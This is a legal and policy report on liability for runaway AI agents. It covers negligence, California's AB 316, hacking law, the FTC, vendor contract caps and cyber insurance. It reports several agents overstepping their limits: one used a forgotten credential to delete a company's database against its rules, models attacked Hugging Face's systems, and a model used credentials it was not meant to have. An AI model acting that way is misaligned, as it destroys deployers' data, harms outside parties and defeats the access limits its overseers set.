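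US courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Suppose a hotel could pay $200 a year for human approval of its agent's unusual bookings, and this would remove a 2% annual chance of a $50,000 loss to a taxi company. The approval step would prevent an expected loss of $1,000 a year, so omitting it looks careless. In practice, the claimant rarely knows the probability, because it depends on how often the agent misbehaves in that kind of work. The taxi company would have almost no idea of that rate, though the vendor might have some.

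Even if the hotel was careless, it might not have to pay the taxi company for lost fares. Courts are often reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial losses, since one mistake can affect the income of thousands of businesses. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that lost income because of a nearby gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage. The taxi company would have a stronger case if the agent had also damaged its equipment.

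### California's bar on the autonomy defence

California's AB 316 removes one possible defence from all three claims. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The statute took effect on 1 January 2026 (Counsel Stack, *California § 1714.46*, 2025).

The hotel therefore could not defend itself by saying that the agent had decided on its own to enter the booking site. AB 316 still lets a defendant present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. The hotel could argue that no reasonable hotel would have expected a booking agent to attack a website, or that the vendor had left out an obvious safeguard.

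The permitted argument about foreseeability can come close to the forbidden argument about autonomy, because an agent's autonomy is often what makes its behaviour hard to predict. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) reports a related concern from TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available.

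AB 316 doesn't create a new right to sue, and the claimant still has to prove negligence or another ground. Its practical effect may be small, since the California Senate Rules Committee knew of no defendant who had used the autonomy defence successfully. The committee gave the Air Canada case as an example of an attempt. It quoted a press account that said the airline had called the chatbot a "separate legal entity", but that phrase was Rivers's summary of the airline's argument.

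The provision on other parties' fault matters more if the hotel and the vendor were both careless. Suppose the taxi company proves a $20,000 financial loss, and a jury assigns 70% of the fault to the hotel and 30% to the vendor. California generally allows the taxi company to collect the full $20,000 from either of them. If the hotel pays, it has to pursue the vendor for the vendor's $6,000 share and may not recover it.

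### The outsider against the vendor

An outsider can sometimes sue a vendor on the theory that the vendor is its customer's agent, in the legal sense of a person or company that acts for another. The leading example is *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software for screening job applicants discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), he had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with companies that used the software.

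The court allowed Mobley to pursue the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. It reasoned that the relevant federal statutes prohibit discrimination by employers' agents as well as by employers, and that an employer can't escape liability by delegating a traditional function such as hiring, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*. The court dismissed a separate claim that Workday was an employment agency, as Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) reports.

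In its 2024 ruling, early in the case, the court decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could make Workday liable. It did not decide whether the software had discriminated. In June 2026, Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* reported that Workday must face California claims over the software.

An outsider can rely on the reasoning in *Mobley* only where a statute imposes duties on a company's agents, as employment discrimination law does. The taxi company has no comparable statute.

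To prove negligence, the taxi company would have to show that the vendor had built or run the agent carelessly. Most of the evidence, including test results and monitoring records, belongs to the vendor or the model provider. A developer's publications can help both sides. Before the PocketOS incident, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes used credentials nobody had meant to give it. A claimant could cite that report to show that the risk was foreseeable, while Anthropic could cite it to show that it had tested the model carefully and warned customers.

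Under strict product liability, a claimant has to prove a defect but not carelessness. US courts have not settled whether software is a product for this purpose. Strict liability usually covers only injury and property damage, so it would probably not cover the taxi company's lost fares.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, even when customers use it as an online service. The agent vendor can be liable, and so can the maker of a defective component, such as the model provider. Neither can exclude this liability by contract. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to incorporate it into national law. The 1985 directive still applies to older products. A vendor may update an agent every few weeks, so there could be disputes about when an old agent has changed enough to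 count as a new product.

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. If the vendor does not comply, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product to be capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes, so a vendor can't defend itself simply by saying that its agent is unpredictable.

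These rules protect individuals. A person can claim for injury, for damage to property unless it is used only for work, and for the loss of data they don't use for work. A private user might qualify if an agent destroyed their family photographs. The taxi company would not, and neither would a traveller who lost only a taxi ride.

A deployer can also count as the manufacturer if it develops an agent for its own use or sells a vendor's agent under its own name. An injured individual could then claim against the deployer under the directive. Negligence claims still depend on national law, because the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

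### Hacking law and the problem of intent

A person who broke into the taxi company's booking site would probably have committed a crime. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue for damage or loss from some violations. But the hotel only wanted taxis, and Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

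Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised this problem on 30 September 2026 at *Rogue AI*, a hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs. He used OpenAI's Hugging Face incident as his example. He said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports, they would read like an indictment that included a confession. But no employee had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

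*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be prepared to prove the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not pursue a CFAA charge over such incidents under the current statute.

Elimu Kajunju of Rimon Law disagrees, arguing that only the first company to have such an incident could plausibly claim ignorance, because everyone now knows what agents can do. This is a good argument about foreseeability, but it doesn't fully resolve the question of intent. A hotel may know that agents sometimes enter other companies' systems but not know that its own agent is inside a particular booking site. That general knowledge is better evidence of negligence or recklessness than of intent.

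Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue*, a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, that a company could be liable under a recklessness provision of the CFAA if it switches off a capable model's safeguards while the model is connected to outside networks. But the provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result, so the access must be intentional even if the damage is only reckless.

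Cohen and colleagues cite two precedents. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld a conviction over a program that had copied itself across many computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim over a remote update that had allegedly damaged a car's system by accident. In both cases, the defendant had deliberately sent out code that would run on other people's machines. Neither case settles whether a hotel would be liable if it had asked for taxi bookings and had not planned to send out such code. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in August 2026 that no court had addressed how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

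Intent would be easier to prove after a warning. Suppose the hotel receives an alert at 10:00 that its agent has broken into the booking site, but leaves the agent running until noon because guests are still waiting. A prosecutor could argue that the access was intentional from 10:00 onward.

A court may soon consider some of these questions. On 29 September 2026, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident under California's computer-access law. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group wants an injunction against unauthorised access to third parties' computers, not damages. OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit.

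An executive order from June 2026 directs the US attorney general to prioritise CFAA enforcement against people who use AI to access computers illegally, but only Congress can change what the statute requires prosecutors to prove. Senator Josh Hawley has announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Hawley planned to introduce the bill, called the AI Agent Accountability Act, with Senator Chris Murphy.

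Ohm suggested amending the CFAA so that victims of an agent's cyberattack could sue its developer or deployer. He also urged Congress to consider strict liability for agents that cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Such strict liability would not cover the taxi company's fares or the hotel's reservation list.

### The FTC and the word "rogue"

Companies and regulators also disagree about whether to call an agent "rogue". Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI" for deleting PocketOS's database, which shifted attention from Railway's software to his customer's. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) uses the term more neutrally for an agent that pursues its goal by methods outside its authorised scope, with or without malicious intent.

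Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objects to language that makes software sound like an independent person. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). He argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said that when AI companies claimed to have lost control of a system, the audit trail later showed that the system had followed its instructions.

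Ferguson's description fits some laboratory incidents reasonably well, since OpenAI and Anthropic had asked their models to find and exploit security weaknesses, though not in those companies' systems. It does not fit PocketOS, where nobody had told the agent to delete anything. Brinsa, a consultant, acknowledges that PocketOS's agent broke its written rules but points out that people had given it the access it used. That access is a better reason than Ferguson's for holding companies responsible, because it applies even when an agent exceeds its instructions and so is "rogue" in Alston & Bird's sense.

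Ferguson's remarks express an enforcement stance that no court has adopted. They also seem to contrast with his position two years earlier, when he was an FTC commissioner. In September 2024, he dissented from the agency's action against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. He argued that the FTC should not treat a tool as illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. The FTC cited his dissent when it set aside the Rytr order in December 2025 (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*).

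In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan regards the Hugging Face incident as a turning point for the FTC. Brinsa thinks Ferguson's two positions are consistent because both base liability on what a company did and knew. The Rytr dissent protects a provider whose customer chooses to misuse its product, but it offers a vendor little protection in a runaway, where the customer has not chosen the harm. The FTC would still have to prove a deceptive or unfair practice. A practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

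The FTC began investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, earlier in 2026, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 30 September 2026). A senior FTC official said that Ferguson had been concerned about the companies even before the Hugging Face incident, according to *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* (Milwaukee Sun).

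In the latest reported step, the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations later and to make senior executives testify. A subpoena of this kind gathers evidence for a possible lawsuit and does not establish that a company broke the law.

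Despite the contrast between "tools" and "rogue AI", Ferguson and Ohm both think that companies should answer for their agents and that existing consumer protection law can apply. Roll Call reports that Ohm also considers state negligence and other civil claims usable. Ferguson wants to test existing laws before passing new ones, while Ohm told Liu that relying on existing laws would lead to "a lot of confusing case law".

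### The deployer against the vendor

The hotel has fewer grounds than an injured individual for claiming the cost of its own lost reservation list. The attribution rules work against it because they treat the agent as the hotel's own tool. The theory in *Mobley* doesn't help either, since the hotel is a customer and the theory lets outsiders hold a vendor liable for work it does for its customers.

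In a negligence claim, the hotel might argue that a careful vendor would have required confirmation before deleting a whole list. In the United States, the economic loss rule would probably be an obstacle. Under this rule, a buyer whose loss from a disappointing product is purely financial generally has to rely on its contract. The Supreme Court applied the rule to maritime cases in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), after defective ship turbines damaged only themselves. State courts have their own versions and exceptions. The rule does not normally exclude claims for damage to other property, but it is uncertain whether deleting a customer's data would count as such damage.

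A vendor could also point to the deployer's mistakes. If PocketOS sued Cursor, it could argue that the advertised guardrails should have stopped the deletion. Cursor could answer that PocketOS had left a powerful token in a readable file and had no recent backup under its own control. In California, AB 316 would prevent Cursor from blaming the agent's autonomy, but Cursor could still raise both of those points.

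The new EU directive would not help a business that had lost only its own data or income. Only natural persons can claim, so a company such as PocketOS could not. A self-employed designer is a natural person but still could not claim for deleted client files, because the directive does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. The preamble extends this exclusion to data used partly for work. Lost income alone isn't covered either. If the agent ruined a laptop that the designer also used at home, the designer could claim for the laptop. Businesses can still sue under national contract and negligence law.

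A claim that the vendor misled its customer avoids some of these difficulties. If a vendor advertises that its agent cannot delete live data and the agent then deletes some, the main question is whether the statement was true. The customer usually must also show that it relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. In a claim against Cursor, PocketOS would probably have to prove that the advertised guardrails were switched on and should have covered the command.

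The FTC also treats small businesses as possible victims of deception. It accused Air AI of misleading entrepreneurs and small businesses about earnings, refunds and its products' performance. DiResta reports that the proposed order includes an $18 million judgment. The case did not involve a runaway agent. Businesses cannot sue under the FTC Act, but some states' consumer protection statutes allow them to sue, while others allow only consumers to.

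A deployer that has compensated an outsider may also be able to recover part of the payment from the vendor, as in the example of the $6,000. It would generally have to show that the vendor was legally responsible to the outsider too. The contract between the deployer and the vendor may change the result.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided a case between a deployer and an agent vendor over a runaway agent. *Moffatt* was a customer's claim against a deployer over wrong information, and *Mobley* is an outsider's pending claim against a vendor over discrimination. Companies may have settled or privately arbitrated other disputes, which usually leaves no public precedent. To find out whether it can recover a loss from its vendor, a deployer therefore has to start with their contract.

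## How contracts and insurance allocate the loss

Most business customers accept an agent vendor's standard terms. These terms tend to make the customer responsible for what the agent does and to limit the vendor's liability to about a year's fees. A customer with a good claim against its vendor can therefore recover very little. Insurance may cover the rest, but insurers wrote most cyber policies with intruders in mind.

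### Four suppliers and their terms

Anthropic and OpenAI supply both models and agents. Cursor is a coding agent, and Vercel is a cloud platform that hosts websites and applications and also offers AI features of its own. Suppliers revise their terms often, so the version matters:

- Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are those published on 23 November 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, gives their effective date as 17 June 2025.
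- OpenAI has a general agreement for businesses and separate rules for particular features, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which it updated on 13 November. The general agreement described here is the version of 1 May 2025. Its replacement, dated 1 January 2026, keeps the 12-month cap and the exclusion of indirect losses, according to ConductAtlas, but the exceptions may have changed.
- Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Business customers still contract with Anysphere, the company that developed it, under Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* as published on 4 December.
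- Vercel's *Terms of Service* are those of June 2026. Vercel has since issued a version dated 19 October.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anysphere (Cursor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the agent's actions | Customer, for all activity under its account | Customer, who must also oversee the agent | Customer, who is solely responsible for code that runs automatically |
| Promise about performance | None; the service comes "as is" | It will match its documentation in all material respects | It will substantially match its documentation |
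| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, including lost profits and data | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Indirect losses, and all lost data, revenue and profits |
| Cap on liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct |
| Vendor's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |

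### Who answers for the agent's actions

The section on agents in OpenAI's terms leaves customers to decide what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and makes them responsible for "actions they [agents] take and content they share". Customers must set appropriate limits, review what the agent does, and raise payment errors promptly with their bank or payment provider.

Vercel's terms go further because they also cover agents from other companies. A customer that lets an outside agent into its Vercel account agrees to be "legally bound" by what the agent does on its behalf. The customer also accepts that the agent is its "electronic agent" under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, and agrees to pay any costs the agent runs up.

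Vercel's *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026) addresses who decides whether an agent's action was within scope. Vercel says customers are responsible for checking that their settings reflect what they intend. In effect, it judges an agent by the scope the agent was granted, so a deletion that the settings allowed counts as the customer's own act, even if nobody wanted it.

A deployer could dispute how the wording applies. Suppose an agent finds a forgotten token in an unrelated file, as PocketOS's did, and uses it to delete a customer's project on Vercel. The customer could argue that it never gave the agent that access and that the agent was not acting on its behalf. Vercel could reply that customers are responsible for keeping their credentials confidential and for everything that happens under their accounts.

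Under Cursor's current terms, a customer who turns on a feature that runs code without asking takes on "all risks", including data loss and outages. Schneider (2025) noted in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* that Cursor had made users bear the risks of using its suggestions since June 2025. Under the current terms, much of a dispute like Crane's could depend on whether the agent was set to ask before running commands.

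A deployer whose Cursor agent damaged a project on Vercel would be responsible for the agent under its contracts with both the agent vendor and the platform operator.

The customer usually also pays for the usage when an agent gets stuck in a loop. Anthropic charges customers all fees their accounts incur. Vercel can send an early invoice when usage looks unusually high, and may give no other warning.

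### Warranties and excluded losses

A deployer's best starting point for recovering a loss is probably the vendor's warranty that the product will match its documentation. If Anysphere promised in Cursor's documentation that the guardrails Crane complained about would block a command, and Cursor ran it anyway, a business customer could argue that Anysphere had broken that warranty.

A customer might still recover almost nothing, because Anysphere excludes loss of data, revenue and profits "whether direct or indirect". Courts treat some lost profits as direct, because the customer bought the service to earn them, and Anysphere's wording excludes those too. Anthropic and OpenAI list lost profits as an example of indirect loss, so a customer of either could try to argue that its own lost profits were direct.

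Proof of gross negligence, meaning carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake, has different effects in different contracts. It removes both the liability cap and the exclusion of indirect losses in OpenAI's 2025 agreement, but only the cap in Anysphere's agreement. Anthropic's agreement makes no exception for it, although the law might not let a company limit its liability for the most serious misconduct.

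Customers who sign up online without a negotiated agreement get less protection. Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, as published on 1 September 2026, give them no warranty and cap liability at the greater of six months' fees or $100. A developer who pays $40 a month could recover at most $240.

### A worked example: a $2 million loss

Suppose a wholesaler pays $120,000 a year for an agent, and the agent deletes the wholesaler's order records during the busiest week of the year. The wholesaler loses $2 million: $1.7 million in profit on orders it could not fulfil, $250,000 for rebuilding the records, and $50,000 for outside investigators. Suppose it can also prove that the vendor broke the contract and caused the whole loss.

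The contract then sets the most it can recover:

Recovery = the smaller of the cap and (total loss − excluded losses)

| Cap | No exclusion | Lost profit excluded | Lost profit and lost data excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120,000 (12 months' fees) | $120,000 | $120,000 | $50,000 |
| $1 million (negotiated) | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | $50,000 |
| None | $2,000,000 | $300,000 | $50,000 |

The last column assumes that the cost of rebuilding the records counts as lost data, which the wholesaler could dispute.

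With the standard cap, the wholesaler recovers 6% of its loss, and excluding lost profit makes no difference because the other losses already exceed the cap. Raising the cap to $1 million increases the recovery by only $180,000 if lost profit remains excluded, but by $880,000 if the exclusion is also removed. A customer that negotiates only the size of the cap may be paying for protection it can't use.

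Even $120,000 is optimistic, because legal costs would reduce it and the cap depends on fees already paid. A customer whose agent runs away in its second month might have a cap of only $10,000 or $20,000.

### Claims by outsiders

An indemnity is a promise to cover certain losses or claims that another party faces. Anthropic, OpenAI and Anysphere all promise to defend customers against claims that their products infringe intellectual property. These promises would not help the hotel whose agent broke into a taxi company's booking site, because the taxi company's complaint is not about intellectual property.

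The customer's promise to the vendor may be more relevant. OpenAI prohibits customers from using its services in a way that violates other people's rights, and the customer has to cover claims that arise from prohibited use. If the taxi company sued OpenAI, OpenAI could ask the hotel to pay. The hotel would answer that it had only asked for taxis, so the break-in was not its "use" of the service. OpenAI's newer clause on responsibility for agents' actions weakens that answer.

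The caps do not apply to indemnities. A deployer that pays $120,000 a year could therefore owe the vendor the full amount of an outsider's $3 million claim, while the vendor would owe the deployer no more than $120,000 for the deployer's own losses. Anthropic's customers, however, do not have to cover a claim to the extent that it arises from Anthropic's own breach or violation of law.

### Logs, help and deadlines

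The contracts give customers few rights to evidence or urgent help. Anthropic and Anysphere require customers to report a compromised account or unauthorised use, but in their main agreements they do not promise to warn customers about a runaway agent, freeze the run or preserve its records. Separate data processing terms cover personal data.

Access to logs is mostly a product feature that the vendor can change. OpenAI writes that administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise "may be able to" see logs of their users' activity. Vercel provides activity logs but owns the logs its services generate.

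Vendors also reserve the right to suspend a service but do not promise to suspend it when a customer asks. Anthropic can suspend access if it believes there is a risk to its services, and it accepts no liability for any loss the suspension causes.

If a deployer cancels its contract after a runaway, the vendor may soon delete the evidence. Anysphere lets a former customer download its data for 30 days and deletes it on day 31. OpenAI's 2025 agreement provides for deletion within 30 days. A deployer is safer if it exports the records, or gets a written promise to preserve them, before giving notice.

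Contracts can also limit when and where a customer can sue. Anysphere's business customers have one year to bring a federal claim and two years for a state one. They must sue in Texas under Texas law, so a Californian company might not be able to use California's AB 316, which bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously, against Anysphere. Anthropic and OpenAI send disputes to private arbitration.

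### Clauses worth asking for

Large customers can often negotiate the standard terms. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that a company base its vendor requirements on gaps in its records of an agent's actions. The gaps in the standard terms suggest five clauses that a customer could seek.

| Clause | What the deployer gains | Why a vendor may resist |
|---|---|---|
| A defined scope of action, such as "may merge customer records, may not delete invoices" | A written standard for deciding whether the agent went too far | The customer controls the permissions, and the vendor can't guarantee what a model will do |
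| A stop on demand, for example within 15 minutes at any hour | Someone who can reach queued jobs and sub-agents | It needs staff around the clock and a way to verify callers, and a sudden stop may cause damage |
| Log retention, for example for 12 months, with a duty to freeze records after an incident | Evidence of what the agent read and did | Storage costs money, and other customers want their data deleted quickly |
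| Notice of model changes | Time to test the agent again | The vendor may depend on another firm's model, and security fixes can't wait |
| A separate, higher cap for unauthorised actions | Compensation closer to the actual loss | One fault could produce claims from many customers at once |

The first clause is harder to write than it looks. When asked about a large bill that an outside tool ran up without the customer's knowledge, Vercel replied that it cannot determine afterwards what a customer knew about. A list of permitted and forbidden actions avoids that problem because both sides can check it against the logs, though it will never cover everything an agent might do.

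The objection to a higher cap is also reasonable, because one fault can cause losses at many customers at once. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers who each pay $120,000 a year, and a faulty update costs 100 of them $2 million each. Without a cap, their claims would total $200 million, well over the vendor's annual revenue of $120 million. The standard cap would limit the total to $12 million. Anysphere tells its online customers that it would not offer the service on the same terms without its liability limits.

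One compromise is to apply the higher cap only to failures the vendor controls. Similarly, the exclusion of indirect losses in OpenAI's 2025 agreement does not apply if OpenAI breaches its security commitments. A deployer could ask for a $1 million cap, with no exclusion of lost profit, for cases where the vendor fails to stop the agent within the agreed time or a documented block does not work. The deployer would still bear the risk of giving the agent too much access.

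Whether a clause prevails also depends on which document contains it. In Anysphere's contracts, the order form prevails over the general agreement, so a special term can go there. OpenAI's *Service terms*, by contrast, including the section on agents, override the customer's agreement if the two conflict, so a customer that negotiates a different division of responsibility needs an express statement that the new clause prevails.

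A small customer will rarely get any of these changes. It can compare vendors' terms before buying and limit the possible loss through narrow permissions, spending caps and separate backups.

### Whether a cyber policy covers a runaway

A cyber policy usually pays for lost income during an outage, system recovery, forensic work, legal costs and ransoms. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report from August, most policies are designed around a specific security event, such as an employee gaining unauthorised access to steal data. An agent can cause a similar loss using access the company deliberately gave it.

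Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurance company Armilla AI, told Reuters that some losses caused by agents would "absolutely fall within cyber policies". He thinks the harder cases are those with no conventional attacker and possibly no unauthorised use of credentials. Armilla sells cover for AI risks, so it benefits if companies doubt their existing policies, but the problem he describes follows from how the policies define an incident.

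The PocketOS deletion would be a borderline case, and *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) uses it to introduce the question. An insurer could argue that PocketOS had installed the agent and that Railway had accepted a valid token. PocketOS could argue that nobody had authorised the agent to use that token, which Crane had created for another purpose. The accounting agent's case would be harder to fit into such a policy, because the agent seems to have used only the access its company had given it.

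Other parts of a cyber policy may be more useful. Some policies cover system failure, meaning an outage without an attack, and many cover accidental disclosure of personal data. A bank whose agent emailed statements to the wrong clients might therefore have a simpler claim than a company whose agent deleted its stock records.

A deployer's contracts could also weaken its insurance claim. Under Vercel's contract, customers "authorize" what connected agents do on their behalf. If a policy covers only unauthorised access, an insurer might cite that clause to argue that the access was authorised. The argument may not succeed, since the contract and the policy serve different purposes, but a deployer should read the two together.

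### Exclusions and specialist cover

So far, cyber insurers have mostly clarified how existing policy wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal. Greg Eskins of the insurance broker Marsh said underwriters see the importance of continuing to cover AI-related events. The insurer QBE treats AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". If an event involving AI leads to a conventional cyber incident, QBE's cyber policies still cover the resulting loss. This should help a company whose agent lets an intruder in, but it leaves open whether losses are covered when there is no conventional incident.

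Some insurers are discussing narrower exclusions. One would exclude systemic events, in which a single model or platform causes losses at many companies at once, a risk that also worries vendors about higher caps. Another would apply when an agent "acting as designed" makes a costly decision, which some insurers may not regard as a cyber event. An insurer that wanted to refuse such a claim could cite Churchill's view that the accounting agent did exactly what its builders had designed it to do.

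Exclusions have gone further in general liability insurance, which mainly covers injury to other people and damage to their property. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. These could matter if an agent damaged another company's equipment, but they matter less for lost profit or deleted records, which general liability policies often do not cover anyway.

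Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell specialist cover for risks such as model underperformance, false output and intellectual property infringement. A runaway may not fit any of these categories. An agent that deletes a database may have performed well on its assigned task, so a buyer needs to check whether the policy mentions unauthorised actions. Insurers also find these risks hard to price because they have few past claims.

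No insurer appears to have publicly reported paying or refusing a claim over a runaway agent. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, suggests that disputes may already be forming. Until one becomes public, the best evidence a deployer can get is a written answer from its own insurer to questions such as these:

- Does "unauthorised access" include an approved agent that exceeds its instructions or uses a credential it found?
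- Does the policy cover lost income and data recovery if there was no attacker?
- Would it pay the bill for a loop of valid but unwanted requests?
- Does it cover claims by outsiders whose systems the agent disrupted?
- Which records would the insurer need to see?

The answer to the second question matters far more to the wholesaler than anything in its vendor's standard terms. With a $100,000 deductible and a high enough limit, a policy that covered the whole loss would pay $1.9 million. The insurer could then normally pursue the vendor in the wholesaler's place, but the $120,000 cap would still apply. If the policy did not cover the loss, the wholesaler would bear at least $1.88 million itself.

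## Arguments for holding the deployer, the vendor or both responsible

Standard contracts leave most of the loss from a runaway with the deployer. Some lawyers and economists would keep it there, some would shift it to the vendor, and others would hold each company responsible for the conditions it could have changed.

According to *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), liability aims to compensate people whom agents harm and to give companies a reason to take more care. These aims can justify holding different companies liable. A rule can also make one company pay first and another bear the final loss. For example, it could require a hotel to compensate a taxi company immediately, then let the hotel recover the money from its vendor.

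### The case for the deployer

The deployer chooses the task, grants the access and takes the benefit. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Dalley, who says the law of human agents rests on the principle that anyone who chooses to do business through an agent must bear the foreseeable consequences. Dalley adds that delegation lets a business expand, which exposes the public to more risk. A hotel clerk might make 50 bookings a day and a software agent thousands, so the hotel can earn more but also harm more people. Ayres and Balkin, whom Kolt also quotes, argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not reduce the care people owe.

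The deployer also has practical control over the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a deployer that can configure, constrain and terminate an agent probably controls it. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security, quoted in Alspach's *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (2026), says companies can't expect AI providers to police themselves in the way every organisation wants, because risk tolerance varies. Kristin Lowery of Optiv says many organisations lack a reliable list of where their agents operate and what they can reach. Both work for firms that sell security services to deployers. Still, a company that doesn't know which agents it runs has a weak case for blaming a vendor for not limiting them.

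*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes how deployers could be negligent by choosing an agent without reasonable checks or by failing to supervise it. Failing to supervise an agent could include failing to supervise its choice of sub-agents.

Deployers can't inspect closed models, and Kolt notes that it may be hard to tell in advance whether a general assistant can do a specialised business task. Employers can't read their employees' minds either, yet they are responsible for much of what employees do at work. But an employer can check references, and a fault in a model update can appear at a thousand companies on the same day, unlike one employee's bad habit. It is therefore fair to hold deployers responsible for precautions they can take without inspecting the model, such as narrow permissions, spending limits and backups.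 It is much harder to justify holding them liable for a defect that none of those precautions could contain.

The argument from benefit is also weaker than it sounds, because the vendor and the model provider usually profit from the agent too.

### Blame on the nearest person

Holding the deployer responsible may lead it to blame one of its employees. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares a person in an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame despite having had little control, and the technology's reputation is preserved.

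One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Misleading information in the control room led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the focus on them hid the roles of the control room's designers and of managers who had ignored a recurring fault.

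Employees who approve an agent's commands all day tend to reject fewer dangerous ones as the requests mount up. If an employee approves a deletion after 50 harmless requests, the log will show the approval, and both the vendor and the employer may cite it in their own defense. The approval should count for little if the people who designed the process knew that employees would stop reading carefully.

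The comparison fits a whole company less well. A deployer can refuse to buy an agent or restrict its access, which gives the deployer far more control than the reactor operators in Elish's example had. But a three-person business that accepts every default setting is closer to those operators.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, tested what happens to blame that people first place on an AI system. They asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors. In one scenario, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website and gives it the password to a server he shares with an electronics shop. The system deletes business data. The electronics shop's owner, who manages the server, has ignored two emails recommending backups.

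At first, participants could assign part of the fault to the AI system, and 36% did so in at least one scenario. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, and asked participants to divide the fault among the victim, the user and the company behind the AI. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, participants moved some of its share to the victim or the user. Much of this shift was consistent with increasing everyone's existing share in proportion, but in 26 verdicts the shift was larger than that. In one scenario, a participant initially assigned 40% to the company and 15% to its AI, then gave the company 30% once the AI was excluded.

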